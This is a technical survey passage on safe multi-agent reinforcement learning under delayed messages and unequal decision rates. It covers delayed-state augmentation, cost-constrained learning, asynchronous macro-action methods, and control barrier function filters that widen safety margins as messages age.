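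Some limits become impossible to meet if waiting also incurs a cost. Suppose the robot blocks the corridor behind it whenever it lets an opportunity pass, and this adds an average cost of 0.12 that counts towards the same limit. With a two-step delay, the robot can still comply by always entering. With a three-step delay, entering costs 0.136 and waiting costs 0.12, so every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.02 and a Lagrange multiplier would rise forever. The designers would have to relax the limit, speed up the channel or give the robot its own view of the doorway.

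### The delayed decision process

The robot's actions do not affect the doorway's status, but in most problems an agent's actions do change the state. An agent that knows only the state from $\Delta$ steps ago must therefore account for what it has done since. The standard approach combines the two in an *augmented state* $x_t$, which lists the last known state and then the $\Delta$ actions taken since, oldest first. With a delay of three steps, for example,

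$$x_t = (s_{t-3},\, a_{t-3},\, a_{t-2},\, a_{t-1}).$$

For one agent with a fixed delay, this restores the Markov property. At the next step the agent learns $s_{t-\Delta+1}$, whose distribution depends only on $s_{t-\Delta}$ and $a_{t-\Delta}$, both of which are in $x_t$. The remaining actions move up the list and the new action is added at the end. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this reformulation preserves optimality, so standard algorithms can solve the delayed problem without modification.

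The augmented state also determines the agent's *belief* $b(s_t \mid x_t)$, which is the probability of each possible current state. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, define the delayed reward as the average of the true reward under this belief. The same definition works for costs:

$$C_\Delta(x_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim b(\cdot \mid x_t)}\bigl[C(s_t, a_t)\bigr].$$

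In the doorway example, the delayed cost of entering on a "free" message is $p_d$. A delayed constrained problem is therefore an ordinary constrained problem with a larger state. The delayed problem is never easier than the original, since an agent with current information could always act as if that information were old. It can also be much larger. With 1,000 original states, five actions and a delay of five steps, it has about 3.1 million augmented states.

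With several agents, an agent's list of its own actions is incomplete because it leaves out what the others did. Suppose vehicle A knows that one second ago B was 40 metres from the junction and travelling at 14 metres per second. B is now 26 metres away if it held its speed, or 29 metres away if it braked at 6 metres per second squared. A cannot tell which from its record of its own actions. To work out how likely each position is, A needs B's policy and the inputs B acted on, which may include late messages from A. If B then updates its policy, A's belief becomes wrong even though the vehicles and the delay have not changed.

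*Delay-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative and Competitive Environments* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) restores the Markov property for the whole team. The paper studies late commands, so its augmented state combines the current state with each agent's queue of actions chosen but not yet carried out. It proves that a set of policies produces the same process of states and rewards in this augmented game as in the delayed one. However, no agent sees the full augmented state during execution. With three agents, each with five actions and a five-step delay, the queues alone have about 30 billion combinations.

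For one agent, late observations and late commands are mathematically equivalent. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rainbow Delay Compensation* that this equivalence fails when there are several agents, because each has its own delay and all of them affect the shared state. A method that handles late commands well may therefore handle late messages poorly.

### Early methods: remembering and waiting

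DAMARL, the method Chen and colleagues built on their augmented game, gives each agent its own queue of pending actions as an extra input. A central critic sees all the queues during training. In a pursuit game with a delay of 0.2 seconds, adding the central critic to a basic learner helped the predators catch a basic prey 5.8 more times per episode, while adding the queues led to 2.3 more catches. At 0.6 seconds, the critic added 5.2 catches and the queues added 8.5. The extra inputs make learning harder, and in one test with delays below 0.2 seconds, agents without them did slightly better.

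Chen and colleagues also simulated four vehicles turning left at a junction without traffic lights. With total delays of 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, the delay-aware vehicles learned to complete the turn without crashing. Vehicles trained by the same method without the queues succeeded less than 40% of the time at 0.8 seconds. These results are weak evidence about the effects of late messages, because most of the assumed delay came from sensors and brakes, and the radio link accounted for about a millisecond.

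*DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022) lets each agent learn how long to wait for messages before acting. A longer wait brings in more messages, but it delays the action while the agent's own observations get older. The critic takes the waiting times as inputs, so it can learn when a message is worth the wait. In the experiments, the mean delays ranged from 10% to 90% of the time between decisions.

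In a junction test with four vehicles and a mean delay of 10%, DACOM balanced collisions and arrivals better than the alternatives. One of them, ATOC, had fewer collisions, but Yuan and colleagues ranked it lower because fewer vehicles arrived in time. Under a strict collision limit, ATOC might have been the better choice. Waiting for a message helps only if it arrives while the agent can still use it. In a pursuit game with mean delays above 70%, DACOM earned about as much reward as agents that did not communicate.

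### Predicting the present

An agent can use its past actions to predict the current state instead of adding them all to the policy's input. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this for policies that learn from delay-free recorded data and then act on late observations. On a simulated one-legged robot, with scores scaled so that 100 corresponds to an expert policy, two standard methods with no adjustment for delay scored between 2 and 9 at fixed delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps. The new method, DT-CORL, scored between 72 and 113.

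DT-CORL trains its predictor together with the policy, so the policy learns from the kind of predictions it will later receive. On the same robot with a delay of sixteen steps, it scored 98.5, against 68.3 for a version with a separately trained predictor. But prediction errors build up over long delays. On a simulated two-legged runner, with data from a moderately good policy, DT-CORL's score fell from 47 at four steps to 28 at eight and 6 at sixteen.

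Prediction also takes time. Zhan and colleagues compared three kinds of predictor over horizons of up to 16 steps. The transformer they chose took about 22 milliseconds, while a diffusion model, which refines its prediction repeatedly, took 665. An agent that chooses ten actions a second would miss six decisions while waiting for the diffusion model.

A single prediction can be unsafe even when it is the best available. In the doorway example, "free" is always the most likely status after a "free" message, however old the message is. A robot that acts on this prediction alone enters every time and breaks the limit when the delay is three steps or more, so it also needs the probability $p_d$. Averages can mislead too, because if B either brakes or accelerates, its average predicted position may be somewhere it would not be in either case. The same problem can affect safety controllers that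 rely on learned state predictors.

With several agents, parts of one observation can have different ages. Fu and colleagues model this by giving each observed agent or object its own random delay. Their method reconstructs the current observation either in one calculation or step by step, with more steps for older parts. Training starts with true current observations and gradually replaces them with reconstructed ones, which helps the agents learn while the reconstructions are still poor. The method approached delay-free performance in some scenarios, while standard methods deteriorated severely.

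If the agents had a cost limit, this training schedule could lead the learner to set the Lagrange multiplier too low, because agents that still see true observations may have a low cost. The cost could then rise as reconstructed observations replace the true ones. Designers should therefore judge safety only from episodes in which the agents use the information they will have after training.

### Training on random delays

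Agents can also learn to handle a range of delays by training on random ones. Suppose the robot's messages are equally likely to be one or five steps old. Without timestamps, the robot cannot tell which, so each "free" message carries an average risk of 0.127 and the robot can enter on 79% of them. With timestamps, it can enter on every fresh message and 73% of old ones, or 87% overall. Both policies have an average cost of exactly 0.1. But if the channel slows until every message is five steps old, the cost rises to 0.16 without timestamps and 0.15 with them. Training on random delays keeps the cost within its limit only for the mixture of delays used in training.

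In *CoDe* (2025), each agent sends information about its longer-term intentions, which go out of date more slowly than its position, and receivers give older messages less weight. Performance was stable under both fixed and varying delays, but slightly lower under fixed ones. When all messages are equally old, the method gives them all less weight, so agents rely more on their own observations and cooperate less.

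Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, ask whether a late message is still worth using. Their method, CDCMA, gives each possible message a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{gain} - \lambda \times \text{delay cost}.$$

The gain is the increase in expected reward compared with receiving no message. The delay cost is the KL divergence between an agent's action probabilities given a current message and those given the late one. This divergence does not measure harm. Here $\lambda$ is a weight that keeps the two terms on a similar scale, not a Lagrange multiplier. An agent requests a message only if its predicted score is positive. Senders include predictions of their own future observations so that the message is still useful when it arrives.

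Gao and colleagues tested CDCMA with random delays of one to five steps, using four delay distributions and four training seeds. On one StarCraft map, its win rate fell from 92% under the mildest distribution to 73% under the harshest. The best of seven competing methods fell from 66% to 45%. In a navigation task, agents trained on the mildest distribution had a reward of −1.93 under the harshest, almost the same as the −1.89 for agents trained on the harshest. This is good evidence that CDCMA tolerates changes in the mixture of delays, but all four distributions had the same maximum delay. In a pursuit game, CDCMA worked best when senders predicted five steps ahead. At ten steps, prediction errors outweighed the benefit. Gao and colleagues left out the DACOM component that sets the waiting time, so their comparison with DACOM does not test waiting.

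CDCMA's score can favour unsafe messages. For example, a robot that stays out of the doorway when it has no message incurs no entry cost and earns no reward. A three-step-old "free" message would cause it to enter, which raises the reward but also raises the cost to 0.136. A safe version would need to score the effect on cost separately.

Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that an agent loses by using one teammate's late messages instead of current ones. The same argument works for cost. If the cost at each step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the increase in expected cost is at most

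$$\frac{2\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_t}\,\right],$$

where $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the agent's action probabilities with the current message and with the late one. The bound confirms that a delay does no harm if it never changes what the agent does, but it is too loose to certify safety. Suppose that the late message changes the probability of braking from 0.50 to 0.55 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, the bound is about 1,000, although the discounted total cost can never exceed 100.

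### Treating every delay as the longest

Lee and colleagues propose a *conservative agent* that holds each observation until it reaches the maximum possible age. This turns a random delay into a fixed one, so any method for fixed delays applies.

The experiments used single simulated robots with uniformly random delays of up to 5, 10 and 20 steps, and five seeds. On a two-legged walker, the conservative agent's returns were 2,843, 2,122 and 1,026 respectively, while a standard agent that ignored the delays never exceeded 65. Without any delay, the standard agent earned 3,306. The conservative agent's results were similar to those under a constant delay equal to the maximum, as the theory predicts. But when balancing a pendulum with delays of up to 20 steps, it scored 567, compared with 934 for a method that predicted the current state.

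The main safety benefit is that the cost no longer depends on how often each delay occurs. If training uses the maximum delay, the expected cost stays the same after deployment as long as no observation arrives later than that. Holding messages also makes all the information from other agents the same age, though an agent still doesn't know what the others have done since. However, agents discard fresh information. With messages that are equally likely to be one or five steps old, the doorway robot could take only 49% of its opportunities, compared with 87% if it used timestamps. A lost message never arrives, so it violates the method's assumption of a maximum delay.

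### What robust constrained learning would guarantee

None of these delay studies sets a cost limit, so none measures constraint violations. Chen et al. and Yuan et al. report crashes or collisions, but their agents learned to avoid them through reward penalties. The other studies report only reward, win rates or similar measures of task performance. Some later vehicle tests measure safety under message delay.

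Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do impose a limit, although their uncertainty concerns how the environment behaves and not when messages arrive. They look for a policy that satisfies its constraints in every model within a chosen set. Applied to a set $\mathcal{D}$ of possible delays, the condition is

$$\max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} J_C^{\,d}(\pi) \le c ,$$

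where $J_C^{\,d}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost when the delay is $d$. If the true delay is in $\mathcal{D}$, its expected cost cannot exceed the maximum, so the policy meets the limit. No one needs to know which delay will occur or how likely each one is. The guarantee still covers only expected cost.

To meet the cost limit for delays of one to five steps, a doorway robot without timestamps could enter only 49% of the time, whatever the actual delay. With timestamps, it could always enter on messages up to two steps old, and 74%, 58% and 49% of the time on messages that are three, four and five steps old. If half the messages were one step old and half were five, it could enter 74% of the time. A robot that knows this mixture in advance could enter 87% of the time, but the robust policy would still meet the limit if the mixture changed. The limit is not guaranteed for delays outside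 the one-to-five-step range, and at a delay of eight steps, a robot that enters 49% of the time has an average cost of 0.139.

Testing only the longest delay is not enough. Suppose the doorway switches between free and blocked with probability 0.95 at each step. A two-step-old "free" message is then wrong only 9.5% of the time, but a one-step-old message is wrong 95% of the time. A policy that always enters on "free" is therefore much more dangerous at a delay of one step than at two. The tests must also include delays that change during an episode, since a policy that is safe at each constant delay may fail when the delay varies.

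Wang and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier and evaluate reward and cost in the worst case. They prove that their method finds a policy that meets the constraint to within a chosen tolerance, provided the multiplier finishes below its cap. The analysis assumes that a policy exists that satisfies the constraint by a margin in every model. No such policy exists for the doorway robot with costly waiting once the set of models includes a three-step delay. Even when a feasible policy exists, the method may not find the one with the highest reward.

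The method found policies that met the constraint in the worst case on randomly generated problems, a frozen-lake grid and a taxi task, while an ordinary Lagrangian method did not. These were small problems with one agent and no delays. A team of agents would also need a much larger set of models. Three agents have six one-way links between them, so five possible delays on each link give 15,625 combinations, even if the delays never change.

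## When agents make decisions at different rates

A vehicle with current messages and a well-trained policy may still fail to respond to danger because it is not yet due to make another decision. If vehicle A chooses an action ten times a second and vehicle B chooses twice a second, B may be unable to respond to A for up to half a second. Decision rates also affect learning, because a cost limit written for one rate can permit much more danger at another.

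### Macro-actions and semi-Markov time

B holds each action for a fixed time. A *macro-action*, or *option*, is more general. It is a small controller that runs until a stopping condition is met. *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) defines a macro-action by the situations in which it can start, a low-level policy that picks an action at every time step, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping. For example, "cross the junction" could be a macro-action that takes three seconds on a clear road and six behind a lorry.

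Choosing among macro-actions turns the problem into a *semi-Markov* decision process. In this model, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) explains, the time until the next decision can follow any probability distribution, provided that it depends only on the current state and action. If a macro-action $m$ starts at step $t$ and lasts $\tau$ steps, its cost is

$$C_m = \sum_{j=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^j\, C_{t+j},$$

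and the expected total cost from state $s_t$ onwards is

$$V_C(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,C_m + \gamma^{\tau}\, V_C(s_{t+\tau})\,\bigr].$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the same formulas for reward. The exponent $\tau$ makes the discount depend on elapsed time, so costs that come after a six-second crossing are discounted more than those that come after a three-second one.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (2013) extends the model to several macro-actions that run at once. If a single decision-maker picks the whole combination and runs it until a joint stopping rule applies, the process is still semi-Markov. But with separate agents, B may be halfway through a macro-action when A makes a decision, and what happens next depends on which macro-action B is running and how long it has been running. The state has to include both facts, and A may not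 know either unless B sends them.

### How the clock changes a cost limit

Many learning methods apply the discount factor once per decision. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ decisions, which is 10 seconds for an agent A that decides every 0.1 seconds and 50 seconds for an agent B that decides every 0.5 seconds. To match A's horizon, B needs a factor of $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$ per decision.

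Suppose a way of driving incurs a cost of 1 per second indefinitely, and the limit on the discounted total is 25. A incurs 0.1 per decision, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its total is $0.1/0.01 = 10$. B incurs 0.5 per decision, so with the same factor its total is 50. The same driving therefore meets the limit for A but exceeds it for B. Changing B's factor to 0.951 reduces its total to 10.2, and also discounting within each half-second, as in the formula for $C_m$, makes it exactly 10.

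The error is reversed if the cost adds 1 for every decision an agent makes while too close to another vehicle. With an undiscounted limit of 25 per episode, A can spend 2.5 seconds too close and B 12.5 seconds. Designers can avoid both errors by defining costs and discounts per second and then converting them to each agent's decision rate.

Recording costs only at decision times can also miss violations. If the vehicles are too close for 0.3 seconds, A records three violations. With random timing, B has a 60% chance of making a decision during that time and otherwise records nothing. B's long-run average would still be right if each record counted as half a second, since $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. But the timing of macro-actions is rarely random. "Cross the junction" starts before the danger zone and ends after it, so records at the start and end would show no cost even if every crossing were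 a near miss. A learner that controls when its macro-actions end could also lower its recorded cost by timing them so that the danger falls between checks. The agent therefore has to keep measuring costs while a macro-action runs.

### Asynchronous actor-critic learning

Xiao and colleagues developed several methods that train policies, or *actors*, using critics. Each agent stores what it observed before a macro-action, the macro-action itself, the discounted reward accumulated while the macro-action ran, and what the agent observed at the end. It updates its policy only when its own macro-action ends.

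A critic shared by all agents needs a rule for when a joint macro-action ends. In one version, Xiao and colleagues end it as soon as any agent finishes its macro-action. Suppose agent B's macro-action lasts five steps while agent A finishes one at every step. The rule then splits those five steps into five one-step segments, and B's update can use a reward that covers only part of its macro-action. If the critic estimated cost in the same way, the update could omit a near miss in B's second step. Xiao and colleagues call this version "technically incorrect" and give each agent a separate critic. These critics still use information from the whole team during training, but each adds up reward over its own agent's macro-actions.

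In the simulated tests, robots pushed boxes, prepared a salad or delivered tools in a warehouse, with 20 training trials of each method. In box pushing, the shared critic did almost as well as separate critics on a small grid but worse on larger ones, where macro-actions took longer. In one of the larger warehouse tasks, the shared critic did worse than fully independent learning. A real robot arm and two mobile robots completed a delivery task using policies trained with separate critics. The experiments measured reward and set no cost limit. In the warehouse, the designers avoided collisions near the arm by giving each mobile robot its own waiting point.

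*Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides other methods for handling the gaps between decisions into discarding and padding. With discarding, each agent keeps data only from its own decisions, so B's records leave out what A chose in the meantime. Padding inserts a filler action whenever an agent is in the middle of a real one, and the learner may then attribute the outcome to the filler. If B commits to crossing and crashes three steps later, padding could attribute the crash to "continue" instead of the decision to cross. Liang and colleagues use a virtual copy of the agent to repeat the original decision at each step, so that decision receives the credit. *Agent-Centric Actor-Critic for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Hong and colleagues, 2025) avoids padding by processing each agent's history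 separately before a central critic combines them. This sped up learning and improved performance in their experiments.

### AsynCoMARL

*Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor et al., 2025) introduces AsynCoMARL, a method for agents that act and communicate rarely. The simulator draws each agent's interval between actions at random and keeps it fixed for the episode. An agent stores its observation, messages, action and reward only when it acts. Two agents can exchange messages only if they are within range and act at the same step. A graph transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, combines the messages for the policy and a central critic. After each episode, the agents update with standard MAPPO.

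In the main test, satellites had to navigate to assigned positions without colliding. The table gives collisions per agent per episode, then the percentage of episodes in which every agent reached its goal. Dolan and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and averaged the results over 100 test episodes.

| Method | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsynCoMARL | 0.45 (97%) | 0.85 (98%) | 2.16 (86%) | 6.38 (86%) |
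| Actor-Attention-Critic | 0.30 (100%) | 1.20 (100%) | 2.52 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) |
| asyncMAPPO | 0.86 (100%) | 6.05 (100%) | 12.30 (100%) | 25.68 (100%) |

AsynCoMARL used 5% to 10% of the possible messages, compared with 8% to 21% for Actor-Attention-Critic. It had far fewer collisions than asyncMAPPO, but Actor-Attention-Critic had even fewer with three and ten agents and always reached the goals. An episode counts as a success even if agents collide, so a 97% success rate does not mean that 97% of episodes were safe. Some other methods had very few collisions because their agents hardly moved.

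In a second task, four rovers relied on directions from four towers. AsynCoMARL succeeded in 50% of episodes and Actor-Attention-Critic in 56%, but Actor-Attention-Critic again used more messages. This task had no collision penalty, and Dolan and colleagues did not report how often the rovers collided.

Two features of the training could keep agents from learning about dangers that arise between actions. The critic discounts by the number of actions taken rather than by elapsed time, and the published pseudocode stores no reward for steps at which no agent acts. Satellites keep drifting during those steps, so a collision then may add no penalty to the training data. It is unclear how much this matters. With three agents, sharing rewards only among those acting at the same step led to 0.45 collisions per agent, compared with 1.21 when all agents shared them. In a short conference version of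 the paper, Dolan, Nayak and colleagues (2025) suggest adding control barrier functions to reduce collisions.

### Adding a cost limit

Neither method has a cost limit, and applying MACPO to them would take more than adding a cost to the stored data, because Gu and colleagues define costs, advantages and policies for agents that all choose at every time step. One way to restore this structure is to treat each moment when any agent finishes a macro-action as a decision point for the whole team, where agents that are still busy can only continue. *ToMacVF* (2025) does something similar during training by having agents whose macro-actions have ended choose new ones while the others' macro-actions stay fixed. For MACPO, each policy would also need inputs showing which macro-actions the other agents are running and how long they have been running them.

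The cost estimates need to follow the new clock. When agent $i$ finishes a macro-action of length $\tau$, an estimate of its cost advantage is

$$C_m^i + \gamma^{\tau}\, V_C^i(x') - V_C^i(x),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the enlarged states at the start and end. The sum $C_m^i$ must include costs that arise while only other agents are making decisions.

The surrogate cost needs a larger change. If each of B's records runs from one of its decisions to the next, it covers five decisions by A. If A's probability of pulling out rises from 0.10 to 0.15 per decision, the chance that A has pulled out by the end of B's half-second rises from 41% to 56%. A surrogate cost based on A's old policy misses this increase, so B's estimate has to use A's new policy for all five decisions.

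Padding can also loosen the trust region. MACPO's robot experiments used a limit of 0.0065 on the average KL divergence. If B makes a decision at only one of every five recorded steps, the other four have zero divergence but still count in the average, so the divergence at the decision can reach 0.0325. B could then raise its braking probability from 0.50 to about 0.625 in one update, instead of 0.557. The average should therefore include only the steps at which B has a choice.

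The coefficient in the cost bound also depends on the decision rate. If every agent decides twice a second and the largest cost advantage is 1, the discount of 0.951 gives a coefficient of about 1,584 instead of 39,600. A held action can do more harm, though, so its cost advantage is usually larger and the bound does not become 25 times tighter. If A still makes ten decisions a second, the coefficient of 39,600 applies.

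The order in which MACPO's agents update their policies does not determine the order in which they act on the road. They update one after another between batches of data, then run their policies on the road, each on its own clock. If A updates first, B can take A's new policy into account in its own update. But on the road, B may commit to crossing 0.1 seconds before A chooses. A can respond to that commitment if it knows about it, but B cannot respond to A's action until its own half-second is over, and changing the update order would not let B react any sooner.

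### Safety between decisions

B therefore needs either a faster safety layer that can interrupt its actions, or actions that remain safe until its next decision. If B is travelling at 14 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 16.3 metres to stop. If a hazard appears just after a decision, B travels another 7 metres before it starts braking. A safety layer that runs ten times a second would cut this delay distance to 1.4 metres, reducing the total from 23.3 to 17.7 metres, even if the policy still runs twice a second. The layer would help little if it received new measurements only twice a second.

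Without a faster layer, B has to check the whole interval before it commits. A check at decision times alone is not enough, and *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) notes that some discrete-time safety filters allow brief violations between samples for this reason. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a margin based on how fast the situation can change. Let $h$ be the distance to the edge of the safe set, $\dot h$ its rate of change, and $M$ a bound on how quickly that rate can change. After a time $u$,

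$$h(t+u) \;\ge\; h(t) + u\,\dot h(t) - \tfrac{1}{2} M u^2 .$$

If $h$ is 3 metres and shrinking at 5 metres per second, and $M$ is 2 metres per second squared, then $h$ is still at least 0.25 metres after half a second. After a full second the bound is −3 metres, so B could not safely commit to an action for that long. The last term of the bound grows with the square of the holding time, from 0.01 metres at 0.1 seconds to 0.25 metres at 0.5 seconds. B must also have a safe action available at its next decision, and the remaining 0.25 metres would be far too little for a vehicle that still has to brake.

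*Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives a maximum holding time, which is the longest an agent can keep the same action under the paper's safety condition. If the condition's two tuning parameters both equal $\lambda$, this maximum is $0.618/\lambda$ seconds, and the safety margin may shrink at a rate of at most $\lambda$ times its current size per second. An agent that decides twice a second therefore needs $\lambda$ to be at most 1.24, which limits its closing speed to 12.4 metres per second when the margin is 10 metres. At ten decisions a second, the limit for the same margin is about 62 metres per second.

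That result assumes obstacles keep a constant velocity during the interval, but A can change its speed five times while B holds one action. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) covers cooperating agents and bounds how far the safety condition can drift between samples, but all agents in its setting change their actions at the same sampling times. For A and B, a bound would have to allow for everything A could do before B's next decision.

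An agent can also learn how long to hold each action. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) train a policy that chooses each action and its holding time. A safety layer predicts the state at the end of that time and, if it is unsafe, switches to a backup controller and the shortest holding time. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone, the average interval between actions was 1.45 to 3.51 times as long as under a classical timing rule. A standard controller with a fixed interval equal to the policy's average was unstable in all three. The policy succeeded because it acted often near danger and rarely when the system was stable.

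Haroon and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method that used the same safety condition as a constraint on average cost. Its intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than the new method's, and it had hard safety violations of up to 35%. This is good evidence for checking each commitment separately, though only for single machines near a known balance point. A constraint on timing is not always a safety constraint. *TARC* (2025), for example, limits how often a robot consults its policy but does not limit the harm it causes.

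*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole macro-action will be safe. It multiplies the safety probabilities of the steps and averages over the ways the macro-action could unfold. Ten steps that are each 99% safe give a probability of about 90%. The agent learns these estimates from experience and chooses less safe macro-actions proportionally less often. If two equally likely macro-actions are 99% and 55% safe, the probability of choosing the riskier one falls from 50% to 36%. This reduces risk but does not provide state-wise safety.

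In one of Ascari and colleagues' simulated city maps, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its previous action, which resembles B's problem. Over ten seeds, an agent with safety estimates learned in advance had 99% fewer violations than a Lagrangian method that also chose among macro-actions, and 98% fewer than a shield that looked one step ahead. When the agent learned the estimates during training, the reductions were 80% and 75%. The study used a single agent, for which the estimates do not depend on how it chooses among macro-actions. In a team, an agent's estimates would depend on the other agents' policies. If A became more likely to pull out, B's estimate for "cross the junction" would understate the risk until B learned from new crossings.

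## Safety filters that allow for old information

A safety filter is meant to keep the agents safe in every state, not just on average. It checks each action against the other agents' positions, so a late message can lead it to approve a dangerous action. Some filters widen the safety margin as a message ages, and others predict what has happened since it was sent. Only the first approach has a proof of safety, and the proof's assumptions are easily violated.

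### The smallest change that keeps an agent safe

Most filters for moving robots use a *control barrier function* $h$, a function of the state that is non-negative in the safe set and negative outside it. For two vehicles, $h$ could be the distance between them minus the smallest safe distance. Ballotta and Talak (2024), in *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays*, give the standard condition on an action $u$ in state $x$:

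$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. For example, if $\alpha(h) = h$ and time is in seconds, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. Because $\alpha(0)=0$, a margin of zero may not shrink, so a system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition never leaves it.

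The filter takes the action $\bar u$ that the policy proposes and looks for the closest action that meets the condition:

$$\min_{u}\; \|u - \bar u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If $\bar u$ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly and its limits are also linear, the filter solves a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

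A safety filter can approve an unsafe action if it relies on an old position. Suppose robots A and B approach each other along a corridor, set their speeds directly, and must stay 1 metre apart. B is 3 metres away and moving towards A at 2 metres per second. The margin is 2 metres, so the filter lets it shrink by at most 2 metres per second. B's motion alone shrinks it at that rate, so A must stand still. But if A's latest message is one second old, it places B 5 metres away. The filter then calculates a margin of 4 metres and lets A advance at 2 metres per second. The gap shrinks at 4 metres per second, twice the permitted rate.

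B's speed matters as well as its position, because $\dot h$ depends on both robots' actions. Ballotta and Talak point out that a single barrier function for a whole team would require every robot to know all the others' states and actions instantly. They prove that a robot can consider only its neighbours if more distant robots cannot affect its safety, but this proof also assumes instant communication.

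### Keeping clear of everywhere a neighbour could be

Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, replace the neighbour's position with a region that must contain it. In their setting, robots chase moving targets and send each other their positions and velocities from time to time. Let $\tau$ be the age of the latest message that robot $i$ has from robot $j$. Robot $i$ predicts that $j$ has kept the same velocity since then:

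$$\hat p_j(t) = p_j(t-\tau) + \tau\, v_j(t-\tau).$$

It then draws a ball around this prediction with radius

$$r(\tau) = \tfrac12 u_{\max} \tau^2,$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the greatest acceleration that $j$ can produce. With $u_{\max} = 3$ metres per second squared, the radius is 0.06 metres at an age of 0.2 seconds, 1.5 metres at 1 second and 6 metres at 2 seconds. A message ten times as old needs a ball a hundred times as wide.

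The ball always contains $j$. The prediction is wrong only because of the acceleration $u_j$ since the message, which changes the velocity first and the position through it:

$$\|p_j - \hat p_j\| = \left\| \int_0^{\tau}\!\!\int_0^{s} u_j(\theta)\, d\theta\, ds \right\| \le \int_0^{\tau} u_{\max}\, s\, ds = \tfrac12 u_{\max}\tau^2 .$$

Robot $i$ must stay outside the ball by at least the safe distance $d_{\text{safe}}$, so its barrier function is

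$$h_{ij} = \|p_i - \hat p_j\|^2 - \bigl(r(\tau) + d_{\text{safe}}\bigr)^2 .$$

If $h_{ij} \ge 0$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|p_i - p_j\| \;\ge\; \|p_i - \hat p_j\| - \|\hat p_j - p_j\| \;\ge\; \bigl(r(\tau) + d_{\text{safe}}\bigr) - r(\tau) \;=\; d_{\text{safe}} .$$

Robot $i$ can calculate $h_{ij}$ from its own state and the last message, without knowing what $j$ has done since.

These robots control their acceleration, which affects $\dot h_{ij}$ only after it has changed their speed. The filter therefore applies the barrier condition twice. It defines $\psi_{ij} = \dot h_{ij} + a_0 h_{ij}$ and requires $\dot\psi_{ij} + a_1 \psi_{ij} \ge 0$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive constants. If $\psi_{ij}$ starts at or above zero, this requirement keeps it there, which keeps $h_{ij}$ at or above zero.

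### Where the proof can fail

Book and Bradley assume that messages arrive instantly, so the ball shrinks to a point whenever one comes in. The position argument also works for messages that arrive late, provided that they carry the time of sending. Suppose a message of age $\delta$ replaces one of age $\tau$. Between the two messages, $j$ can have moved the predicted position by at most

$$\tfrac12 u_{\max}(\tau-\delta)^2 + u_{\max}(\tau-\delta)\,\delta = \tfrac12 u_{\max}(\tau^2 - \delta^2).$$

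The new ball has a radius of $\tfrac12 u_{\max}\delta^2$, so it fits inside the old one. A robot that was clear of the old ball is also clear of the new one, so $h_{ij}$ cannot become negative when a message arrives.

The acceleration limit has to be correct, however. If the designers assume 3 metres per second squared and a neighbour brakes at 6, then after one second it is 3 metres from its predicted position, twice the radius of the ball. The filter also needs an extra margin for errors in the reported position or in the robot's estimate of its own position, because the proof assumes both are exact.

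The proof also requires that $\psi_{ij} \ge 0$ each time a message arrives. Unlike $h_{ij}$, $\psi_{ij}$ depends on velocity and can drop suddenly. Suppose two robots start at rest 13.5 metres apart, exchange messages, and accelerate towards each other at their limit of 3 metres per second squared. With $d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$, $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 3$, both robots satisfy their filters throughout the next second, and $\psi_{ij}$ is 56 at its end. New messages then show that they are 10.5 metres apart and closing at 6 metres per second, and $\psi_{ij}$ falls to −16. To satisfy the filter, each robot would have to brake at 5 metres per second squared, but its limit is 3. The robots are in no immediate danger, since each could stop within 1.5 metres, but the proof no longer applies.

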